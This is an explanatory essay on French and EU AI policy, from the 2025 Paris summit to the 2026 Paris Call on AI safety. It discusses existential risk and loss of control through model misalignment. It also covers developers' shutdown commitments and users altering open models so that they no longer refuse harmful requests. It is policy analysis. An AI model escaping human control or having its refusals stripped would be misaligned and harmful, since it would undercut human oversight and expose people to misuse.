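The signatories of the short declaration wanted to widen access to AI, make its effect on labour markets positive, limit its environmental harm and cooperate on its governance. They agreed to launch a platform for public interest AI and create a network of observatories on AI and jobs. They also agreed to do more about the environment, but made no substantial commitments on it. The AI Commission had asked France to use the summit to found a World AI Organization with binding standards, but the declaration created no such body.

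The United States and Britain both refused to sign the summit statement, for almost opposite reasons. A British spokesperson told the *Financial Times* that it did not give enough practical clarity on global governance or deal adequately with harder questions of national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusion, diversity and the environment, which made up most of its substance.

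Vice President JD Vance gave the American view in his speech to the leaders, warning against hasty legislation and attacking two European laws. He said the Digital Services Act pushed companies towards censorship and the data protection regulation burdened small firms. He left before Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke. Yet her speech was closer to his than the walkout suggests, since she too talked mainly about investment and said that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs".

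Macron had wanted the Americans in Paris and had adopted much of their language on investment and speed, but they still did not sign the summit statement. France kept the social and environmental wording, which preserved the support of 60 other signatories.

### What remained of the public-interest agenda

The platform in the declaration became Current AI, a foundation that supports open data, open software and other AI resources that anyone can use. It started with $400 million from governments, philanthropic foundations and companies including Google and Salesforce, and aimed to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Current AI revives Villani's idea of data as a common good, but even its five-year target is only about 2% of the €109 billion in commercial plans.

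Bouverot, who had organised the summit as Macron's special envoy, said there that AI could help limit climate change but warned that its current path was unsustainable. France, the United Nations Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union launched a Coalition for Sustainable AI, with companies and several countries among its members. They wanted common ways to measure AI's environmental impact and research into models that need less energy.

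In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp welcomed Current AI but called the coalition "window-dressing". They lead AlgorithmWatch, a group based in Berlin and Zurich that investigates automated decisions. They objected that everything in the coalition's founding document was voluntary. Their criticism is fair as far as emissions go. But the standards may be useful even without obligations, because buyers and regulators can't compare models by energy use until there is an agreed way to measure it. Clean electricity solves only part of the problem, because data centres also need water and a steady supply of new chips.

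### Supporters and critics

Industry had reason to be pleased with the summit, where more than 60 companies and investors presented the EU AI Champions initiative with pledges of €150 billion. Von der Leyen added €50 billion through the European programme InvestAI. According to Caroli, investors and companies looked for business in one place, while researchers and associations in effect held a separate summit at around 100 side events.

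She also noticed that Macron didn't mention fundamental rights, trustworthiness or human-centred AI when he described a European model of AI, although European officials had usually spoken in those terms since 2020. He spoke instead of intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children and teenagers.

Müller and Spielkamp thought European leaders were copying the United States. They questioned the assumption that progress requires ever larger models, which use a great deal of energy and water and concentrate power in a few companies. They wanted public money to go to smaller systems that solve particular social problems.

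In France, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, the Solidaires trade union and others launched a coalition called Hiatus a few days before the summit. They argued that the state and employers were imposing AI on people without asking them, often to cut costs. In October 2024, some of them had been among fifteen organisations that asked the Conseil d'État to stop the family benefits agency from using an algorithm that scores households to decide whose payments to check. The algorithm gives higher scores to people with low incomes or no job. Villani's public auditors would have examined this kind of system. Without them, the associations had to obtain and study the source code themselves.

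One critic, Alondra Nelson, addressed Macron, Vance and other guests at a dinner in the Élysée Palace on 10 February. Nelson is an American sociologist who had led work on President Biden's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights". In *Three Fallacies* (Nelson, 2025), she rejected the ideas that AI exists for the sake of efficiency, that safety and rights come at the expense of innovation, and that public benefits will arrive by themselves. Her first point is close to Villani's claim that AI is not an end in itself. To support the second, she said that environmental standards had led to catalytic converters and that aviation rules had led to safer aircraft.

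Those examples disprove the claim that regulation always slows innovation. They are less useful for judging a particular law, since in both cases regulators knew the harm they wanted to prevent and could measure it. The rules for general-purpose models deal with harms that are harder to measure, and a badly designed duty could cost a small developer a lot without protecting anyone. Macron's demand for simpler rules can be reasonable for some duties and wrong for others, a distinction neither speech discussed.

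In November 2024, OPECST's rapporteurs had proposed that the summit look at AI as a whole rather than only at its dangers, a view the organisers shared. They also wanted a single system of global governance under the United Nations, rules for the whole chain of AI production from chips to applications, a European research programme with several neighbouring countries, and a role for Parliament in preparing the summit. The American refusal to sign even a non-binding text shows how far off a single global system was, though the research programme had better prospects.

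### Rules and investment in 2026

France moved from seeking simpler rules under the Act to seeking a delay. In July 2025 Mensch and more than 40 other European executives asked for a two-year pause, although Mistral signed the code of practice for general-purpose models the same month. At a summit in Berlin on 18 November 2025, France and Germany called for a twelve-month delay to the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. The next day the European Commission proposed delaying many of these duties for longer, until as late as December 2027.

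The Act's high-risk list includes software for recruitment, credit and welfare benefits. The assessments required for these systems were the closest France was going to come to the audits Villani recommended. Companies had a legitimate grievance because the technical standards for compliance were late. But delaying the requirements for that reason also leaves job applicants and benefit claimants, who did not cause the late standards, without the Act's protection.

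Events in 2026 strengthened the argument for building models and data centres in Europe, but had little bearing on how strictly Europe should regulate them. In June, the American government tightened access to the most advanced models of Anthropic, a leading American developer. *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Europe's dependence on American AI dominated the G7 meeting in Evian and the VivaTech trade fair in Paris days later. The AI Commission had warned in 2024 that relying on foreign suppliers was dangerous, and the American restrictions were an example of that danger.

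On 2 December 2026 Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, chaired a meeting of technology companies at the Élysée. Seven countries, including France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, joined the European Commission in launching the European Future AI Initiative. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes a research laboratory that will combine public computing capacity with private investment, similar to what OPECST proposed two years earlier. Eight European groups, including Mistral, Airbus and BMW, promised to speed up AI development, with projects that could generate up to €150 billion a year, according to Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026). González (2026) reported from Paris in *Europa reivindica su papel en la inteligencia artificial* that large companies also asked for faster administration and more resources for infrastructure.

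Macron called for more public and private investment to keep up with the United States and China. He also warned companies against replacing junior employees with language models, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026). The AI Commission had expected AI's overall effect on French employment to be positive, so the warning suggests he was less sure this would be true for people starting their careers.

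Macron was stricter about children. In November 2026 he said he wanted AI banned wherever it threatens them, while France was drafting a charter to protect its citizens from the dangers of AI, according to Euronews' *Macron wants AI banned wherever it threatens children* (2026). A ban would go further than most of Villani's measures. It is also consistent with the European model he described in 2025, which included protecting children but not general rights. He has been willing to restrict particular uses of AI while asking for lighter duties on developers.

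Macron can't stand again in 2027. Five of the candidates to succeed him debated AI on the television channel BFMTV on 4 December 2026: Marine Le Pen, Édouard Philippe, Raphaël Glucksmann, Gabriel Attal and Bruno Retailleau. All five wanted "sovereign" AI for France but disagreed about taxing the technology and about European digital rules, according to *Quelle IA souveraine veulent les candidats à la présidentielle ?* (Loupia, 2026).

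Much of the debate concerned the civil service. *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), by the parliamentary television channel LCP, reports that Retailleau, of the conservative Républicains, thought AI could free up nearly 300,000 posts. He would move half of those staff to front-line work and not replace the other half when they retired. Philippe, who had commissioned the Villani report as prime minister, also wanted fewer civil servants but ruled out dismissals. Le Pen, of the far-right Rassemblement national, wanted AI to make civil servants more productive and said she did not aim to dismiss them. Glucksmann, the Socialists' candidate, opposed job cuts and wanted profits from AI and robots to help fund the welfare system.

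The parties had already divided over regulation at a debate in Marseille in September. *IA : le débat ne fait que commencer*, in the left-wing magazine *Regards*, described the left as wanting more regulation and the right as wanting to let entrepreneurs work. Olivier Faure, the Socialist leader, proposed an international scientific panel like the one on climate, regular summits to agree on common rules, and an authority to assess the risks of AI systems. Manuel Bompard of the radical left party La France insoumise also called for international regulation, along with public investment and economic planning. Sarah Knafo of the far-right party Reconquête thought AI could replace 800,000 civil servants. Everyone spoke of sovereignty, but some meant attracting American technology companies to France and others meant doing without them.

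## Existential risk in French policy, from 2018 to the Paris Call of 2026

On 9 November 2026, Macron hosted a meeting at the Élysée on the dangers of the most advanced AI models. France and the other signatories of its declaration, the Paris Call, listed loss of control among the risks they would work on together, although the official organising Macron's Paris summit had said less than two years earlier that there was no evidence of that risk. Three weeks after the meeting, Macron gathered technology companies to speed up European AI.

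### From Villani to Bletchley

Villani said little about extreme risks in 2018. He called existential threats "speculative considerations" and focused on the algorithms people already encountered in daily life. This was a sensible priority because scoring software was already influencing loans and policing, while no AI system could yet hold a sustained conversation on any subject a user chose. But the auditors he proposed would not have told the government whether existential threats were becoming less speculative.

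The government accepted stronger language in November 2023, when it signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British AI summit. The declaration states that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and mentions problems of control that could arise if a model did not follow human intentions. The wording of the 2026 Paris Call was therefore less new for France than it seemed.

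France, however, disliked the emphasis at Bletchley. According to the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, talk of existential risk prevailed there, and France promoted a view that recognised AI's risks but also stressed its benefits. The commission's members hoped other countries would come to share this view.

### Why the AI Commission was not afraid

The members called the first part of their March 2024 report "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it". They wrote that people should not be afraid of AI as long as they stayed vigilant, as with any tool. In a 2023 survey that the members cited, however, 68% of French respondents wanted a pause in AI development, as did 79% in China and 74% in the United States.

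The members expected AI to bring both imaginary and real dangers, as earlier technologies had, and wanted a proportionate response. They recalled that people once feared the speed of trains would blind passengers, which proved groundless, but that railways also caused real accidents that governments had to deal with. They also cited worries around 1900 about being electrocuted in the street. They added that there would be many AI tools rather than one AI, and that a hospital system needs different precautions from an advertising system.

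The comparison with railways works well for mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or an invented legal case, because people can learn from them, as engineers study a train crash to build safer trains. People who worry about existential risk have in mind an accident after which nobody could correct the mistake, and the history of railways offers little guidance on that.

The members were also fairly relaxed about malicious use. They saw nothing to suggest that AI would permanently favour cybercriminals, provided that defenders could use it too. They thought that generative AI made chemical or biological weapons no easier to produce than an online search did. They relied on a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which had asked teams to plan a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. The study found no significant difference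 in how workable the plans were. But RAND had tested the models of 2023, so its result could quickly go out of date.

The members wrote that "today's AI systems will not lead to the end of humanity". They argued that no AI could yet surpass people at every task, let alone threaten the whole species. Their claim was about the systems of early 2024, whereas the experts they were answering had mostly warned about later ones, so both sides could be right.

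The members partly recognised this. They thought the extreme scenarios were hypothetical and could not be the "alpha and omega" of AI policy, but they wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems to anticipate new risks. A diagram in the same chapter includes "critical emergent behavior" among the risks to society, though the members did not discuss it there.

They were careless with the warnings. They described a declaration by 60 experts and celebrities that compared the risk of extinction with pandemics and nuclear war, but the footnote cites a different text, an open letter of March 2023. In that letter, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The Center for AI Safety published the statement on extinction two months later. Hundreds of people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google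 DeepMind and Anthropic.

Later in the report, the members considered AI that is smarter than people. They expected machines to overtake humans in more and more areas, gradually and at an uncertain pace. Robots would take longer than digital assistants, because many physical tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines. In their pessimistic scenario, manipulated information weakens democracy, many workers can't compete with machines, and a few companies hold the most advanced technology. The scenario does not include a system that people can't stop.

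Gradual progress would help by giving governments longer to react, but it would not be enough by itself. A company could keep releasing systems that it controls a little less well each year, because each step looks small.

A counter-report involving 14 experts and five organisations accused the commission of ignoring many specialists. Judging by the text, the charge is plausible. Yann LeCun and Arthur Mensch, who both sat on the commission, are outspoken sceptics about existential risk. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun for their work on neural networks, had reached the opposite conclusion by 2023. The commission's chapter does not convey this sharp disagreement among leading researchers.

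### "Science fiction" at the Paris summit

Anne Bouverot, the commission's co-chair, later organised the Paris summit. In an interview beforehand, she said the British summit had taken place at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT, when there was "a bit of a science fiction moment". Loss of control was not on the Paris agenda because, she said, "there's no evidence of that risk today".

Critics reported a blunter message from the summit itself. *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, complained that Bouverot had dismissed existential risks as "science fiction". *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, gave a similar account of the opening address. In the interview, at least, she was describing the mood of 2023 and made no prediction about future systems.

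Her remark about evidence was close to what most experts thought of the models of the time. Bengio had chaired the International AI Safety Report, which about 100 experts published less than two weeks before the summit. They broadly agreed that existing systems were not capable enough to escape human control, but disagreed widely about the next several years. That disagreement was a good reason to put the subject on the agenda. Governments had commissioned the report at Bletchley, but Transformer and RUSI both reported that in Paris it was discussed in a back room.

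The summit was also the deadline for promises that companies had made in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen developers, including Mistral, had agreed to publish how they measured severe risks and to say at what level of risk they would not develop or release a model. Meta, Microsoft and several others published these frameworks around the time of the summit, but Mistral did not. RUSI reported that participating organisations hurriedly arranged presentations of the frameworks in hotels around Paris. Transformer concluded that the summit had ignored the Seoul promises entirely. Because the promises were voluntary, a public comparison in front of heads of government would have been one of the few ways to put pressure on a company that had not kept them.

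Some participants were more satisfied. Rebecca Finlay leads the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, researchers and associations. In Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025), she said the right people were discussing safety and responsibility in Paris, even if the official results did not show it.

On 31 January 2025, ten days before the summit, the French government announced INESIA, a national institute for the evaluation and security of AI. It connects four existing bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, which gives regulators technical help. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry run it jointly. INESIA's work includes studying systemic risks to national security, testing how reliable models are and helping to apply AI regulation.

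INESIA gave France some of the evaluation capacity the AI Commission had asked for. The government set it up as a network without its own legal status, not as a new agency. Still, officials were preparing to test advanced models while the summit's organiser was playing down existential risk, the most extreme reason for testing them.

### The case for putting present harms first

AlgorithmWatch, which criticised the Paris summit for other reasons, has argued against concentrating on superintelligence. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote that they took both current and long-term risks seriously, but they thought extreme positions, optimistic or pessimistic, rested on weak analysis and undermined effective governance. They wanted governments to concentrate on who is accountable for AI.

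The French algorithm that scores families receiving benefits shows why accountability rules matter, since one can see whom it might harm without a theory of superintelligence. Such rules could also help regulators prepare for more powerful systems by making someone legally responsible for a system and giving outsiders the right to inspect it.

Bouverot also emphasised present harms. In a *Q&A* with Context, she warned that AI could quickly worsen the damage social media does, particularly to children.

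Mensch has gone further, calling extreme risks "still science fiction" and describing talk about them as largely a deliberate diversion. He worried instead that a few companies would control the assistants through which people get their information, and could use them to influence elections. He pointed out that these same companies were talking about extreme risks.

Mensch's concern about concentration is reasonable, and the AI Commission shared it. But a company's warning can be true even if the company benefits from giving it, and Bengio and other academic researchers who don't sell chatbots give similar warnings. Mensch also had a commercial interest, because heavier safety duties would have raised Mistral's costs.

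In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025), who teaches at Georgetown University, welcomed the summit as a chance to marginalise existential risk for good. MacCarthy considered this more important than the apparent victory of innovation over regulation, which had received most of the press coverage.

RUSI found that the summit's discussion of present harms was also "notably muted", which makes the summit harder to defend on these grounds.

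### The case for acting early

The critics thought governments had to prepare before the danger was certain. Bengio told Axios that science showed major risks arriving soon enough that leaders had to take them much more seriously, and that the summit had missed the opportunity. Transformer reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the draft declaration's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude".

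Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, compared the summit to the film *Don't Look Up*, in which politicians and the media refuse to acknowledge an approaching comet. He told The Guardian, in *'Engine of inequality'*, that "asteroid denial is back in full swing". The comparison treats the danger from AI as established, which is what the two sides dispute, since nobody can predict AI's course the way astronomers can calculate a comet's.

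A better argument is that governments may have little time to prepare. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said during the week of the summit that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, could arrive within five years. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected human-level AI by 2027 and thought it almost certain by 2030. Both run companies that benefit from high expectations, so their forecasts warrant some caution. But treaties, standards and testing methods take years to prepare, and a government that waits for proof of loss of control may have none of them ready.

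RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* connected this argument to the investment pledges. It cited research suggesting that developers were far from able to control their systems reliably, and argued that the international race to invest would probably increase the risks. On this view, France's data centre plans were adding to a problem that it had left off the summit's agenda.

Transformer made the related argument that countries competing with one another may take risks they would not choose together, because each has an incentive to put its own industry first. It said the Paris summit had demonstrated this by failing to produce an agreement that the United States and Britain would sign. Stronger safety commitments might have persuaded Britain, but there is little reason to think they would have persuaded the United States.

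### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the full text of the Paris Call. The signatories pay particular attention to misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also want to reduce "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The text does not mention extinction or existential risk, so France recognised loss of control as a risk in 2026 without endorsing the more extreme claim that it could lead to human extinction.

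The first commitment is to build a common framework for evaluating and managing the risks of the most advanced models. Signatories will develop shared technical standards and publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. They will also create a public collection that could include testing methods and results. This would help a country without its own testing institute judge a model.

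The second concerns responsibility. Developers promise to disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of, and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise to have ways of shutting down models "within their control", including during training and when only their own staff use them. Internal use matters because a dangerous model could cause damage before its release. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

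A developer can't shut down copies of an open model that other people have downloaded. The Paris Call acknowledges a related danger, that users can alter such a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, but it also calls for preserving the benefits of openness. Its signatories include Mistral and Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. In 2024, the AI Commission had judged that open models were not significantly riskier than closed ones.

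Under the third commitment, signatories will share information about serious incidents and set up rapid alerts. Governments will offer confidential channels for employees to report dangers without fear of retaliation. The language on a new international cooperation mechanism is weaker, as signatories only see value in exploring whether one would help.

Some of this already applied in Europe under the EU AI Act, and the code of practice that Mistral signed includes loss of control among the risks to assess. The Paris Call could make more of a difference in countries without such a law.

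### Who signed and who stayed away

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists fewer governments but more companies as signatories than the Dutch page, which appeared a day later.

| | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
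| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia | The same companies without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None |

The declaration remained open to new signatures, which probably explains the extra governments but not the missing company. The text also differs slightly between versions. Those on the Dutch site and in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian version, which may be an earlier draft, does not.

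Britain had refused to sign the 2025 declaration, so its appearance on the Dutch list is a gain for France. Bengio, one of the summit's best-known critics, supported the Paris Call through LawZero, his AI safety organisation. France obtained more specific commitments than in 2025, but from a much smaller group. China and India, which had both signed in 2025, do not appear on the 2026 lists.

The United States did not sign either, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Google and Meta were also missing. The US government's absence weakens the text even for the American companies that did sign. They promised to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, but their own government has not promised to establish any.

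The French safety centre CeSIA objected that the Paris Call lacks a means of enforcement. Stanciuc also noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. The text contains no penalties or deadlines, and no level of danger at which a developer must stop. A company could therefore test a model, publish an alarming result and release the model anyway without clearly breaking its commitments. In 2025, CeSIA had helped organise an international appeal for "red lines" that no AI developer could cross, but the Paris Call does not include any.

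The objection is correct, but the commitments could still be useful. Shared tests and incident reports would give governments some of the evidence they need to agree on limits later, if enough developers publish their results. The Seoul commitments, which the signatories cite as part of the groundwork for their own, are not an encouraging precedent.

### What officials said had changed

Macron gave only a general explanation. "As we have already seen, this poses real risks to our collective security," he wrote after the meeting, as translated in Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. He said AI was advancing very quickly and that developing it had to go together with anticipating its risks. He named no particular incident and did not mention Bouverot's 2025 remarks.

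Macron's choice of words suggests that he came to the subject through national security. On 14 October 2026 he had devoted an entire defence council, the meeting in which the president decides on military and security matters, to AI. Loupia (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace*, noted that French companies' own security obligations still depended on a cybersecurity law that the Assemblée nationale had not debated in full session, almost two years after the European deadline.
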